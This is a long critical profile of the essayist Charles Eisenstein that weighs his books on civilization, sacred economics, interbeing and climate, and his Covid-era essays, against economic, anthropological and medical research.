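# Charles Eisenstein: his education, books, essays and work for the Kennedy campaign

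## From Yale and Taiwan to The Ascent of Humanity, 1967 to 2007

Charles Eisenstein (born 1967) is an American essayist and speaker who writes about civilization, money, ecology and, more recently, politics and artificial intelligence. He argues that the crises of the modern world share a root he calls the "story of separation", the belief that each person is a separate self in a world of objects to be managed. He hopes a "story of interbeing", in which a person exists through relationships with other people and nature, will replace it. His first readers found him through alternative magazines and the internet. He gained more during the Occupy protests against economic inequality in 2011, and many more after he posted an essay in the first month of the Covid pandemic. From 2023 he wrote speeches for Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign.

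*The Ascent of Humanity* (2007), Eisenstein's 600-page history of the human species from the first cells to nanotechnology, already contains most of what he has argued since. It mainly criticizes the belief in progress through control, the assumption that life gets better as people measure, predict and manage more of the world.

### Yale, Taiwan and the years of odd jobs

Nearly everything known about Eisenstein's early life comes from him. In *About Charles*, the biography on his website, he describes himself as a sensitive, bookish child who sat over school worksheets feeling that life was not supposed to be like this. He graduated from Yale in 1989 with a degree in mathematics and philosophy, but said he "didn't really apply" himself there in *Charles Eisenstein*, an interview for Buddha at the Gas Pump, a web series about spiritual awakening. None of the usual careers for graduates attracted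 him, so he went to Taiwan, learned Chinese and found work as a translator, which led to other business. He also read a great deal about health, physics, biology and globalization, and says he picked up Eastern spiritual traditions "through osmosis".

It is uncertain how long he stayed in Taiwan. He writes of spending "most of my 20s" there, and VoiceAmerica's *Charles Eisenstein* likewise places him in Taiwan for his twenties and then back in Pennsylvania. Chelsea Green's *Charles Eisenstein* and The Rowe Center's *Charles Eisenstein* both give a decade, and nine years is also reported. North Atlantic Books, for many years his publisher, credits him with ten years as a translator, but he may not have spent all of them in Taiwan. If he left Yale at 21 or 22 and stayed a full decade, he would have returned after turning thirty, so either his own phrase is loose or the decade is a round number.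 None of these accounts dates his return.

In his late twenties he entered what he calls "a long period of intensifying crisis". Paid work he did not care about became unbearable, and he stopped doing it. The Rowe Center lists the jobs that followed as college instructor, yoga teacher and construction worker. *Charles Eisenstein*, his presenter's page at the Massachusetts yoga centre Kripalu, also describes him as a Kripalu Yoga teacher, and an older biography of his, which Kindred Media still carries, mentions time spent teaching yoga. Eisenstein now says that he trained as a Kripalu Yoga teacher but found he "definitely didn't want to teach yoga". He may have taught a little and disliked it.

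Eisenstein taught college at Penn State. His older biography places him in the department of Science, Technology, and Society. The current one gives only his job title, "temporary employee type 2", and says the experience confirmed his aversion to academia. Neither gives dates, but The Ascent of Humanity (2007) describes his classes in the present tense, so he was probably still teaching while he wrote it. He reports that every semester he asked his students to choose among four reasons for being there. Between 70 and 90 percent chose a degree and a good job, and 2 to 5 percent chose a thirst for knowledge. He took this as a sign that anxiety about survival governs modern life, though such a poll can hardly distinguish anxiety from ordinary prudence.

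According to Kindred Media, he joined the Health Arts and Sciences faculty at Goddard College, a small experimental college in Vermont, in 2009 and was surprised to feel at home there. Shareable's *charleseisenstein* lists the same post. The evidence for both teaching jobs is his own statements and contributor notes that are probably based on them.

He had already published two short books. *The Open Secret* appeared in 2001 through AuthorHouse, a self-publishing company, and he leaves it out of the book list in his current biography. *The Yoga of Eating* (2003) proposed a way of choosing food without first deciding which of hundreds of competing nutritional theories is right. He now says it contains his later ideas "in an immature form". Since childhood he had wondered where the wrongness in the world comes from, and he says the answer then came to him in a single day, when he was 36. He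 spent four years writing it down, and went through bankruptcy and exhaustion during that time.

### The argument of The Ascent of Humanity

Eisenstein asks how inventions that each improved on what came before, such as the digging stick and fire, added up to a world in crisis. He rejects the common answer that people have misused neutral tools. He argues that anyone who picks up a tool to improve the world already stands apart from it as its manager, and that greater power widens the gap. He sees greed as a symptom of this separation, because people who feel cut off try to enlarge themselves with possessions.

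He then looks for when human separation began. The novelist Daniel Quinn had blamed farming, and the anarchist writer John Zerzan had gone further back, to language, number and art. Eisenstein traces a weak form of separation to the beginning of life, since a living cell keeps its inside different from its outside. Stone tools and fire strengthened it. The campfire divided the world into a lit circle for people and a wild darkness beyond. Over hundreds of thousands of years, tools and taught skills grew into what he calls a "separate human realm", a human-made world in which people increasingly live.

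Symbolic language extended that realm. A noun puts many different things under one label. He suggests that people will hesitate to fell a tree if they see it as a particular tree rather than one more in a forest. Counting goes further, because counting five things requires treating them as alike. He sees a moral danger in this, since few leaders could bring themselves to hurt a baby in front of them, yet they do it at a distance, through statistics. He wants people to remember that nouns leave something out, but he does not propose giving them up.

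His favourite evidence here is the Pirahã, a small hunter-gatherer people in Brazil whom the linguist Daniel Everett had studied for years. By Everett's account they had no number words, colour terms or creation myths, and did not learn to count even after months of lessons. Eisenstein believes they have resisted abstraction and so live closer to reality. In *Number as a Cognitive Technology* (2008), Michael Frank, Everett and colleagues later found that Pirahã speakers could match a row of objects exactly while they could see it, but made mistakes when they had to remember the quantity. This suggests that number words mainly help people keep track of amounts, but it does not show that people who have them see less of the individual object.

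Agriculture turned the labels into real divisions between good land and bad, crop and weed, owner and animal. The early states then organized labour. Eisenstein borrows from the historian Lewis Mumford the idea that the first machines were the workforces that built the pyramids, with standardized human beings as their parts. In the seventeenth century, the habit became a scientific doctrine. Galileo confined science to size, shape, quantity and motion and set aside colour, sound and smell as secondary. Descartes hoped that knowledge of nature's forces would make people its "lords and possessors". Eisenstein reasons that if matter moves only when something pushes it, it has no purposes of its own to respect, and a person's power depends only on how much force he has and where he applies it. He calls the resulting ambitions the Scientific Program, which aims at complete understanding, and the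 Technological Program, which aims at complete control.

The Washington Beltway, the ring road around the American capital, is the book's clearest example of its claim that control defeats itself. In the 1960s, residents looked forward to driving around the whole city in an hour. The new road made the land beside it attractive to developers and made driving more attractive than public transport. Houses and cars multiplied until the road jammed, so planners widened it and built others. Each decision made sense given the traffic at the time, but together they brought still more houses and cars, and so more traffic.

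Economists have since found that American highways behave roughly this way. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner show that driving in metropolitan areas rises almost in proportion to new interstate lanes. So Eisenstein is right about the congestion, but he gives no credit for the extra journeys, which benefit the people who make them even if the road is as crowded as before.

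In his other main example, fertilizer, the first applications raise yields sharply. Meanwhile, the land loses topsoil and minerals, pesticides kill the natural predators of insect pests, and the farmer needs larger doses to maintain his yields. If the farmer stops, his harvest falls below its original level. Eisenstein compares this to drug addiction, in which doses rise as their effect weakens, and to the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's theory that societies collapse when added complexity brings ever smaller returns.

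From such cases he concludes that unintended consequences come from the attempt at control itself, and that better engineering cannot remove them. The examples do not support so broad a conclusion. Vaccination ended smallpox and then the need for smallpox vaccination, which is the opposite of an addiction. The book is weakest on medicine. Eisenstein writes that coronary artery disease had "retreated little, if at all, in thirty years". In the same year, Earl Ford and colleagues (2007) reported in *Explaining the Decrease in U.S. Deaths from Coronary Disease, 1980–2000* that the American death rate from the disease had roughly halved in two decades, and credited medical treatment with about half of the fall. Eisenstein also expected life expectancy to stagnate and probably begin to fall within ten years unless medicine changed direction. In the United States it did slip after 2014, largely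 because of drug overdoses, and an epidemic that began with prescribed painkillers fits his pattern well. Worldwide, life expectancy kept rising until the pandemic.

Eisenstein answers the smallpox case by granting that fixes work in the short term ("it really does work") but says that their harms appear later or elsewhere. He doesn't say when those harms must appear or how to measure them, so it is hard to see what success could count against his argument. The argument is much stronger as a warning about particular systems, where a remedy increases the demand for itself or erodes whatever made it unnecessary.

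He expects collapse next, followed by an Age of Reunion. People would keep technology and specialized work, somewhat as the cells of a body specialize without being at war, but would take part in nature instead of trying to master it. He compares the turning point to the first steps of Alcoholics Anonymous, in which people admit they are powerless and then surrender to something larger. His own life had followed the same course. In a chapter on his "personal Age of Reason", he recalls making decisions by comparing lists of pros and cons, doubting every decision, and giving up the method only after a series of crises. This parallel helps explain the book's confidence, but a civilization may not break down and recover the way a person does.

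### Foragers, farmers and the evidence

Eisenstein's argument depends on early foragers having lived fairly easy lives. The usual explanation of technology, which he calls the "anxiety theory", is that survival was precarious and frightened people invented things to feel safer. If Stone Age people were mostly at ease, the theory fails and some other motive must have driven the search for control.

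His main source is the anthropologist Richard Lee, who recorded the activities of !Kung foragers in the Kalahari Desert for four weeks and found that they spent about twenty hours a week getting food. Making tools and clothes and other necessary tasks brought the total to forty, so their workload was closer to a forty-hour job than the famous twenty hours suggests. Eisenstein compares the forty hours with eighty for a typical American, including commuting, shopping and housework, but gives no source for the American figure.

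Anthropologists have argued over Lee's figures for decades. In *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"*, David Kaplan (2000) objected that four weeks is a short sample and that the result depends on what the observer counts as work. Other foragers work longer hours. *Men's Time Allocation to Subsistence Work among the Ache of Eastern Paraguay*, by Kim Hill and colleagues (1985), reports that men spent close to seven hours a day on subsistence work. The best support for Eisenstein came after his book, in *Engagement in Agricultural Work Is Associated with Reduced Leisure Time among Agta Hunter-Gatherers*, by Mark Dyble and colleagues (2019). Some of the Agta, who live in the Philippines, have taken up farming, while others still mostly forage. The study put the foragers' working week at about twenty hours and the farmers' at about thirty. Comparing neighbours within one people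 avoids many of the problems of comparing the Kalahari with Pennsylvania. Eisenstein is probably right about the leisure of some foragers and wrong to treat the !Kung as typical.

Spare time is a poor measure of security, however. Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan (2007), in *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers*, estimated that only about 57 percent of forager children lived to fifteen, and that illness caused most deaths. Eisenstein calls infectious disease rare before dense settlement and mentions children killed by lions and hyenas. Losing two children in five causes far more dread than the rare disease and predators he describes, and gives people a reason to want more control over the world.

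Eisenstein already says that he does not mean to idealize foragers, and he lists their cold, hunger and occasional murders. He also warns that outsiders bring disease and disorder, so twentieth-century figures may describe damaged societies. That is a fair caution, but it applies to Lee's figures too. A better reply would be that hardship need not bring anxiety, since people can bury many children and still not worry constantly about tomorrow's food. The accounts he quotes of hunters eating everything in camp, sure of finding more, suggest this. If he is right, the anxiety theory is too simple, but the desire to keep children alive remains a good explanation for a great deal of technology.

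Eisenstein calls agriculture an acceleration of something older. Following the geographer Jared Diamond, he describes how people gradually moved from following herds and scattering seed to depending fully on crops. Archaeological evidence has favoured that view. In *The Dawn of Everything*, David Graeber and David Wengrow (2021) stress that wild cereals in the Middle East were fully domesticated only about three thousand years after people first cultivated them, and that some peoples took up farming and then dropped it.

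He still attributes too much to farming. He says it gave rise to the ideas of work as toil and of the stranger, to written law and to sacrifice to angry gods, and that it ended the view of food as a gift. Yet the fishing peoples of North America's northwest coast stored large amounts of salmon, had hereditary nobles and kept slaves without growing grain. Food storage and settled life may matter more than farming, and the carefree hunter who saves nothing is only one of several kinds of forager. This barely weakens his idea of a slow drift with no single fall, but it makes the stages much less orderly than his chapter headings suggest.

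### How the book reached readers

Panenthea Press of Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, published *The Ascent of Humanity* in March 2007. The press was very probably Eisenstein's own, since it also issued his booklet *Transformational Weight Loss* that year, and North Atlantic Books described him in a later biography as living in Harrisburg. The copyright page lets anyone reproduce the text for non-commercial purposes if they credit him and, online, link to the book's website.

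He also put the whole text there. The print edition cost $25. On the online edition's opening page, *Table of Contents*, he asked readers to decide a fair price and told them they were welcome to pay nothing. He meant this as a small working model of the gift economy the book predicts, in which goods change hands without a set price and create ties of gratitude. He still offers all his books free and asks only for donations, according to *Preliminaries*, a page of his online archive.

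The audience grew slowly and mostly online. A radio programme, *Unwelcome Guests*, broadcast a reading that later became an audiobook. Eisenstein wrote regularly for the web magazine *Reality Sandwich*, where the publisher North Atlantic Books says he built "a vast online following", though it gives no figure. The economic writer David Korten praised him in *Ode* magazine as one of the "up-and-coming great minds of our time". North Atlantic published his next major book, *Sacred Economics*, in 2011. Penguin lists a paperback reissue of *The Ascent of Humanity* under the same imprint in February 2013, six years after the Harrisburg edition.

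## Money, relationship and climate: the books of 2011 to 2018

In *The Ascent of Humanity*, Eisenstein traced separation back to the first cells and tools. In *Sacred Economics* (2011), he argued that money lent at interest keeps it going now. In his account, interest forces an economy to grow, and growth comes mainly from selling people what they used to share or give each other.

In his introduction, he calls a thing sacred if it is unique and closely connected to whatever made it. A tomato that a neighbour grew and gave away fits this definition, unlike a supermarket tomato that could have come from anywhere. Money meets neither condition, because dollars are interchangeable and carry no history.

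### Where does the interest come from?

Suppose a bank creates $100 by lending it to a business at 5 percent interest. At the end of the year the business owes $105, but only $100 exists. Eisenstein says somebody has to borrow the other $5 into existence, and that banks lend to people who can show they will earn more than they borrow. Each new loan leaves a larger debt, so either the economy produces more every year or some borrowers go bankrupt.

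Eisenstein takes the puzzle from a parable by the Belgian economist Bernard Lietaer, which he retells in the book's sixth chapter, *The Economics of Usury*. A stranger gives each family in a village ten leather tokens to replace barter and asks for eleven back in a year. He never makes the eleventh, so one family in eleven must lose all its tokens if the others are to pay. Neighbours who used to save each other's crops before a storm become less willing to help. In Eisenstein's continuation, the stranger offers new tokens to anyone who promises to breed more chickens, and the unwanted chickens eventually ruin the village.

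The loans also determine what people do with land. A banker will refuse to lend a million dollars to someone who wants to buy a forest and leave it standing, because the forest will earn nothing to pay the interest. The banker will lend the money to someone who plans to clear-cut the forest and sell the timber for two million. Eisenstein thinks this pressure also led to paid child care, bottled water and the two-thirds of American meals that he says people no longer prepare at home. When there is too little left to sell, he expects lenders to take what borrowers already own.

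The $5 is not missing, however. The puzzle compares an amount of money with a year's payments, and the same dollar can be spent many times in a year. Suppose the business spends its $100 on wages and its workers spend their wages on its goods, so that it has $100 again. It pays the bank $5 in interest. The bank spends the $5 on salaries and dividends, and the people who receive them spend the money on the business's goods. The business has $100 again and repays the loan. It has paid $105 with $100, and it can do the same next year without selling any more. Eisenstein comes close to seeing this in his appendix, where he writes that money has little effect until somebody spends it.

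This answer holds only if the bank spends the interest it earns. If the bank keeps the $5, the business comes up short and somebody has to borrow more. In 2009 the Swiss economist Mathias Binswanger argued that modern economies need some growth because banks must hold back part of their profits as a cushion against bad loans.

Jackson and Victor (2015), in *Does credit create a ‘growth imperative’?*, tested the idea with a computer model of a national economy in which every payment by one group is income for another. In the working-paper version, they quote Eisenstein as one of its supporters. Companies in the model owed $3 trillion at 5 percent, or $150 billion a year in interest, and banks had to hold safe assets worth 8 percent of their loans. Households received the banks' profits as dividends and spent them. The model economy could stay the same size, and it could also stop growing without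 crashing. Cahen-Fourot and Lavoie (2016), in *Ecological monetary economics*, reached the same conclusion with a simpler model.

The later debate has mostly gone against Eisenstein. In *Consistency and Stability Analysis of Models of a Monetary Growth Imperative* (2017), Oliver Richters and Andreas Siemoneit compared several competing models and found that an economy needed growth only if somebody in it, such as the banks, kept saving and never spent the proceeds.

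These results refute Eisenstein's arithmetic, but they do not show that real economies could easily stop growing. To study interest by itself, Jackson and Victor made the companies in their model pay out all their profits and only replace worn-out equipment. Real companies reinvest to expand, and an article on the website Resilience identifies this as the real cause of growth. *The Structure Agency Relation of Growth Imperative Hypotheses in a Credit Economy* derives the pressure to grow from unemployment, which rises when an economy grows too slowly to give everyone work. Eisenstein may well be right that it is hard for capitalist economies to stop growing, but if these are the reasons, abolishing interest would not be enough to change that.

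He is also too sure that interest rates exceed economic growth, and his claim that people get rich faster by owning money than by producing things depends on it. In *Public Debt and Low Interest Rates* (2019), Olivier Blanchard reported that the American economy had grown by an average of 6.3 percent a year since 1950, before adjusting for inflation, while one-year government debt paid 4.7 percent. Eisenstein has a better case when he argues about who pays interest to whom. Richer people own most of the bonds and bank shares, so interest tends to move money towards them whether or not the economy grows.

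### Money that loses value

Eisenstein's main remedy comes from Silvio Gesell, a German businessman who spent years in Argentina. Gesell noticed that people with potatoes or newspapers must sell them soon, while people with money can wait, and can charge others for using it. In 1906 he proposed banknotes that would stay valid only if the holder kept buying stamps for them. If the stamps cost 5 percent a year, $100 becomes $95 after one year, $90.25 after two and about $60 after ten. Most people would rather lend such money without interest than hold it as it loses value.

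In *Negative-Interest Economics*, Eisenstein updates the scheme by having central banks charge commercial banks 5 to 8 percent a year on their reserves. Banks would charge their depositors a little less and lend at zero or minus 1 percent. In his example, a borrower asks for $1 million and promises to repay $900,000 over four years. The bank would gladly agree, because at minus 7 percent a year an idle $1 million would shrink to about $750,000 over the same period.

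Eisenstein hopes negative interest would save forests. At 5 percent interest, a forest that earns $1 million a year forever is worth $20 million today, so its owner makes more by clear-cutting it for $50 million. Under negative interest, a dollar next year is worth more than a dollar now, so the owner would keep the trees.

Eisenstein also writes that zero or negative interest would make it worthwhile for a business to spend $100,000 on solar panels that save it $1,000 a year. But the panels would take a century to pay for themselves at zero interest, and about 35 years at minus 5 percent, which is longer than manufacturers usually guarantee them. Such rates would also help people build dams or open mines, since those projects also cost a lot at first and pay back slowly. Eisenstein wants to tax pollution and the use of natural resources as well, and he admits that neither measure would be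 enough alone.

The best-known trial took place in Wörgl, an Austrian town that in 1932, during the Depression, issued notes that lost 1 percent of their value each month. The town paved roads, built bridges and collected back taxes, and unemployment fell. The national government then banned the notes. Eisenstein concedes that these results may have come from the extra money, or from the currency being local, rather than from the monthly loss of value.

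He also insisted that central banks could introduce negative interest without rebuilding the financial system. The European Central Bank did so in 2014, when it began charging banks for their deposits, and in 2019 Denmark's Jyske Bank offered a ten-year mortgage at minus 0.5 percent. But the European rate never went below minus 0.5 percent, a tenth of the mildest rate he had in mind, and the bankers who set it wanted to restart growth, while he wanted an economy that could do without it.

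At 5 percent, people would try much harder to avoid the loss. John Maynard Keynes, who admired Gesell, warned that they would turn to foreign money, jewellery and gold. Eisenstein answers that gold is expensive to guard, that bank deposits would lose value along with cash, and that a land tax would stop people from hoarding land instead. His only answer on foreign money is the hope that all governments will act together or share a currency, which makes the plan much less practical than he suggests.

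The charge would also help pay for a social dividend, an equal payment to every citizen that would ideally cover the bare necessities. In *Summary and Roadmap*, Eisenstein compares it to the yearly cheque that Alaskans receive from the state's oil revenue. But the charge would raise little. He puts the American monetary base (cash and bank reserves) at $1.6 trillion in July 2009. A five percent charge on that would bring in $80 billion a year, or about $260 for each American. Nearly all the dividend would have to come from his other sources, such as pollution fees and payments for the use of land and minerals.

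Eisenstein is much less careful at the end of the book, where he predicts the next two centuries. He expects every bank balance and purchase to become public, since people in gift cultures know who is generous and who hoards. He also writes that five or ten existing technologies seem to violate the second law of thermodynamics, and that humanity will receive free energy when it has learned to live in the spirit of the gift. Nobody has shown such a device working. The prediction follows from his belief that people's perceptions cause scarcity, and it weakens a book whose monetary proposals had the support of serious economists.

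### Living by gifts, and the Occupy protests

Eisenstein thinks decaying money would make people behave more like hunters with too much meat. A hunter who shares a large kill loses nothing, because the meat would otherwise rot, and his neighbours will feed him when his luck is bad. Someone with spare cash would have the same reason to lend it. Unlike the hunter, a lender in a city does not know his neighbours, and Eisenstein accepts that lenders would still need contracts and courts. His zero-interest loans therefore resemble ordinary loans more than gifts.

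As with *The Ascent of Humanity*, he tried to apply the idea to his own work. His publisher agreed to let him post *Sacred Economics* online one chapter at a time, partly to keep the book in what he called the spirit of the gift. Shops still sold the printed book at an ordinary price. The page *RFK Jr The Defender Podcast* (2022) on his website lists a course named *Living in the Gift*. He has also let people choose what to pay for courses and events. He recommends that businesses state their costs honestly and invite customers to give something on top.

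Eisenstein is quick to spot a false gift. A woman once invited him into a group named "Gifting", whose members each gave $10,000 to the person who had recruited them and then found four new people to give them $10,000 each. He asked her whether she was taking money from her friends, and he never heard from her again. When he was broke, he was also annoyed by spiritual friends who blamed his attitude towards money. He wants people to feel abundance, but he does not tell the poor that their feelings alone are to blame for their poverty, which is one of the book's more appealing sides.

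*Sacred Economics* came out two months before protesters occupied a park near Wall Street in September 2011. In an essay that October, *No Demand Is Big Enough*, Eisenstein defended their refusal to issue a list of demands, because he thought any demand politicians could grant would fall short of what the protesters wanted. He appeared in *The Revolution Is Love*, a short film about the protests, and a year later he wrote in the *Guardian* in favour of an Occupy plan to buy people's debts cheaply and cancel them. He contributed to the movement as a writer and speaker, not an organizer.

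### Interbeing and small acts

*The More Beautiful World Our Hearts Know Is Possible* (2013) takes its title, slightly altered, from the conclusion of *Sacred Economics*. It is a more personal book, for readers who agree the world needs to change but doubt that they can do anything about it.

Eisenstein borrows the word "interbeing" from the Vietnamese Buddhist teacher Thich Nhat Hanh, who often said that a sheet of paper contains a cloud, because trees need rain to grow. In the story of interbeing, people are likewise made of their relationships, and Eisenstein means this literally. In his view, people therefore harm themselves when they harm others, and each person has a gift that the rest of the world needs.

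Eisenstein concludes that the best way to interrupt the story of separation is to give somebody an experience that does not fit it. Someone who believes that people look out only for themselves will struggle to explain a stranger's generosity, or forgiveness from a person he has wronged. Eisenstein thinks that banks, prisons and armies rest on the same belief and weaken as it does. He adds that even acts nobody sees have an effect, relying on the biologist Rupert Sheldrake's idea of "morphic resonance", which holds that once something happens in one place, it happens more easily elsewhere, even without any contact between the two places.

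Part of Eisenstein's argument is metaphysical, and no experiment could settle whether a person exists through relationships or merely has them. He also makes a psychological claim, that kindness can soften a suspicious person, and most readers will have seen this happen. But he needs evidence for his causal claim that such changes spread until they alter institutions.

There is some evidence that small acts spread. In *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks* (2010), James Fowler and Nicholas Christakis analysed experiments in which strangers played games for money in changing groups. Players who met a generous partner gave more in their next group, and the effect reached people three steps away, but meanness spread in the same way. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues found that a determined minority could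 overturn a group's habits once it made up about a quarter of the members. So small acts can add up if many people perform them where others can see. Unseen acts can't spread this way, and Sheldrake's theory has no good experimental support. If the theory were true, it would presumably help cruelty spread as well.

*Publishers Weekly* was more impressed and called Eisenstein "one of the seminal and pioneering storytellers of this new world". He has since come to rely even more on personal choice. In 2011 he thought that crisis would push people to change. He now believes that ecological limits will not force humanity onto a wiser path and that people will have to choose it one by one, and he explains why in *The Collapse of Our Mythology*, a recent episode of the podcast *The Great Simplification*.

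### Forests before carbon

*Climate: A New Story* (2018) applies the criticism of measurement in *The Ascent of Humanity* to the environmental movement. Eisenstein argues that campaigners have reduced a dying planet to a single number, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. A government can then count it as progress to flood a valley for a dam, or to replace a forest with a plantation that supplies wood to power stations. People who love a particular river or forest learn that it matters only for the carbon it stores.

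Eisenstein prefers to think of the Earth as a living body, with forests, soils and wetlands as its organs. A body whose organs fail will die even if its temperature is normal. So he puts protecting intact ecosystems first, repairing damaged ones second, ending pollution by pesticides, plastics and other poisons third, and cutting greenhouse gases fourth. He expects emissions to fall anyway, because people who protect every landscape will not allow coal mines, oil wells or pipelines in them.

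Later research supports his emphasis on water. Trees draw water from the soil and release it into the air, where it can fall again as rain. *Tropical Deforestation Causes Large Reductions in Observed Precipitation* (2023), by Callum Smith and colleagues, uses satellite records to show that rainfall drops where people clear tropical forest, and drops more when they clear larger areas. A climate policy that counted only carbon would leave out this loss of rain, which harms nearby farmers.

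But repairing ecosystems cannot replace cutting fossil emissions, because the world emits more carbon dioxide than ecosystems could offset. In November 2025, the Global Carbon Budget projected that fossil fuels and cement would release about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, and that deforestation and other changes in land use would add roughly 4 billion. *Natural Climate Solutions* (2017), by Bronson Griscom and colleagues, estimated that protecting, restoring and better managing forests, farmland and wetlands could prevent or absorb at most just under 24 billion tonnes a year while still leaving the world able to grow enough food. Even if every country did all of this at once, about 18 billion tonnes a year would remain.

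The gains would not last forever either, since a mature forest takes up carbon far more slowly than a growing one. Lidong Mo and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Integrated Global Assessment of the Natural Forest Carbon Potential* that forests outside cities and farmland could hold another 226 billion tonnes of carbon. That equals about 830 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 22 years of fossil emissions at the 2025 rate, and the trees would need many decades to absorb it.

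Eisenstein's order of priorities also leaves out the damage warming does to the ecosystems he wants to save. Heat, drought and fire make forests worse at absorbing carbon. The same Global Carbon Budget attributes about 8 percent of the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1960 to the weakening of land and ocean sinks by climate change. Local protection also won't always keep fossil fuels in the ground. A well-run offshore gas field may do little visible damage to the sea around it, but burning the gas still warms the planet. Eisenstein is right that forests could still disappear after a switch to clean energy, but continuing to burn coal, oil and gas will make them much harder to save.

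The argument appealed to environmentalists and also to people who distrusted official climate policy. In June 2022 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an environmental lawyer who by then led the anti-vaccine group Children's Health Defense, interviewed Eisenstein on his podcast in an episode titled *Beyond CO2*.

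## Pandemic essays and the Kennedy campaign, 2020 to 2026

By the time Kennedy interviewed him in June 2022, Eisenstein had spent two years questioning lockdowns, vaccine mandates and what he saw as censorship. He did this almost entirely through his own outlets, where his publisher had no say over his work, including the essay that ended their relationship. He posts essays on his website, where anyone may copy them with credit, and has a podcast, *A New and Ancient Story*. His main outlet is now a newsletter on Substack, a platform for emailing work to subscribers, where he also publishes essays on artificial intelligence. The Washington Examiner's *Top RFK Jr. adviser spent months airing dirty laundry on candidate* put the newsletter's readership at over 78,000 during the 2024 campaign, and Eisenstein gave a figure of 80,000 after it ended.

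### The Coronation

Eisenstein posted *The Coronation* (2020) on 27 March, about two weeks after much of Europe and America began to lock down. The essay is about 9,000 words long. Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, recommended it to his 4.5 million followers, and it was later translated into 19 languages.

In the essay, Eisenstein asks why governments grounded aircraft and closed schools within weeks to slow a virus, but had never done anything comparable for the five million children who, by his figure, die of hunger each year. He thinks the difference is that a virus comes from outside, and modern institutions know how to fight an enemy. He grants that quarantine and hand-washing work against this one. Addiction, obesity and despair offer nobody to fight, so in his view the same institutions leave them alone and welcome a threat they can handle. He compares them to a man with a hammer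 who has been pounding on screws for years and finally sees a nail. Even if fighting is the right response to the virus, by this analogy, institutions will then trust that approach more when they face problems it doesn't suit.

He expected many of the controls to outlast the emergency for this reason, even without a conspiracy. He also connected them with the fear of death. People who believe they are separate selves see death as total annihilation, he argues, so they will give up almost anything to postpone it. He asked whether he would want every child in the country to stop playing for a season to reduce his own mother's risk of dying, and said no formula could answer the question. The title comes from the Latin *corona*, a crown. He hoped the pandemic would be an initiation, after which people would govern themselves by something other than fear.

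The question about children was a good one that few officials were asking in public that spring. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues (2023) reviewed studies from 15 countries in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning during the COVID-19 pandemic* and estimated that pupils lost about a third of a school year's learning. Eisenstein was mostly wrong about how permanent the restrictions would be, since nearly all governments had lifted them by early 2023.

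His estimate of the danger was much too low. When he updated the essay in late April, he put the fatality rate near 0.2 percent and guessed that 200,000 to 300,000 Americans and 2 million people worldwide would die. At that rate, 660,000 Americans would have died if everyone had caught the virus, so he was also assuming that fewer than half would catch it. More than 1.1 million Americans died. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi et al., 2023) puts the worldwide toll for 2020 and 2021 alone at 14.8 million. He repeated that nobody knew the true numbers, and elsewhere in the essay he allowed for a toll as high as 15 million. But he compared the disease to the Hong Kong flu of 1968, and a reader weighing hugs against lives would reasonably want to know that the worldwide toll was about seven times his guess.

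The medical part is weaker still. Eisenstein presents "terrain theory", which treats germs more as a symptom of illness than as its cause. He supports it with Italian figures showing that fewer than 1 percent of the dead in one analysis had no serious chronic illness, and that three quarters had high blood pressure. But most of the dead were old, and most old Italians have high blood pressure anyway, so its frequency among the dead is weak evidence for the theory.

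### Scapegoats and vaccines

In August 2021, with vaccines plentiful in rich countries and the Delta variant spreading, Eisenstein posted *Mob Morality and the Unvaxxed*. He took its theory from René Girard, a French literary scholar who believed that revenge had been the greatest danger to early societies, because each killing provoked another. A companion essay explains Girard's view that these feuds stopped when the whole crowd turned on one victim and killed him or her. The calm that followed, he thought, seemed to prove that the victim had caused the trouble, and people later repeated the killing as a ritual whenever a new crisis threatened.

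Crowds choose victims on the margins of the group, because a full member has relatives who will avenge him and a complete outsider makes a poor stand-in for the group's own quarrels. They did this when they murdered Jews during the Black Death. Eisenstein thought the unvaccinated were ideal victims of this kind. They were easy to identify, they belonged to no single party, and others already associated them with contamination. On this theory, a crowd could choose them whether or not they endangered anyone.

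Eisenstein's own evidence of hostility toward the unvaccinated is slight, consisting of some insults on an acupuncture page on Facebook and a father whose children lost a play date. Much better evidence came later from *Discriminatory attitudes against unvaccinated people during the pandemic* (2023), a survey of people in 21 countries by Alexander Bor and colleagues. It found that vaccinated people were as prejudiced against the unvaccinated as people commonly are against immigrants and minorities, while the unvaccinated showed little such prejudice against the vaccinated. Eisenstein had also imagined a world in which people needed a vaccine pass to leave home. In November 2021, Austria ordered the unvaccinated to stay indoors except for work, food shopping and a few other purposes.

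So he was right about the exclusion, and earlier than most. Girard's theory explains it less convincingly. People resent anyone who benefits from a common effort without contributing, and Eisenstein himself observes that many got vaccinated out of civic spirit. This resentment explains the insults without any sacrificial instinct. It also explains why most European governments could drop their passes in 2022, when vaccination was doing less to stop the virus spreading, without first finding another scapegoat.

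Whether the resentment was fair depends partly on the vaccines, a subject Eisenstein handled badly. He wrote that they were "much more dangerous, less effective, and less necessary than we are told", and declined to argue the point because readers who trusted official sources would reject his sources. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* that the vaccines prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in one year. In *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024*, John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) assumed a less deadly virus and less protective vaccines, and still estimated that vaccination prevented about 2.5 million deaths, or one for every 5,400 doses. The estimates differ enormously, but the vaccines were very successful even by the lower one.

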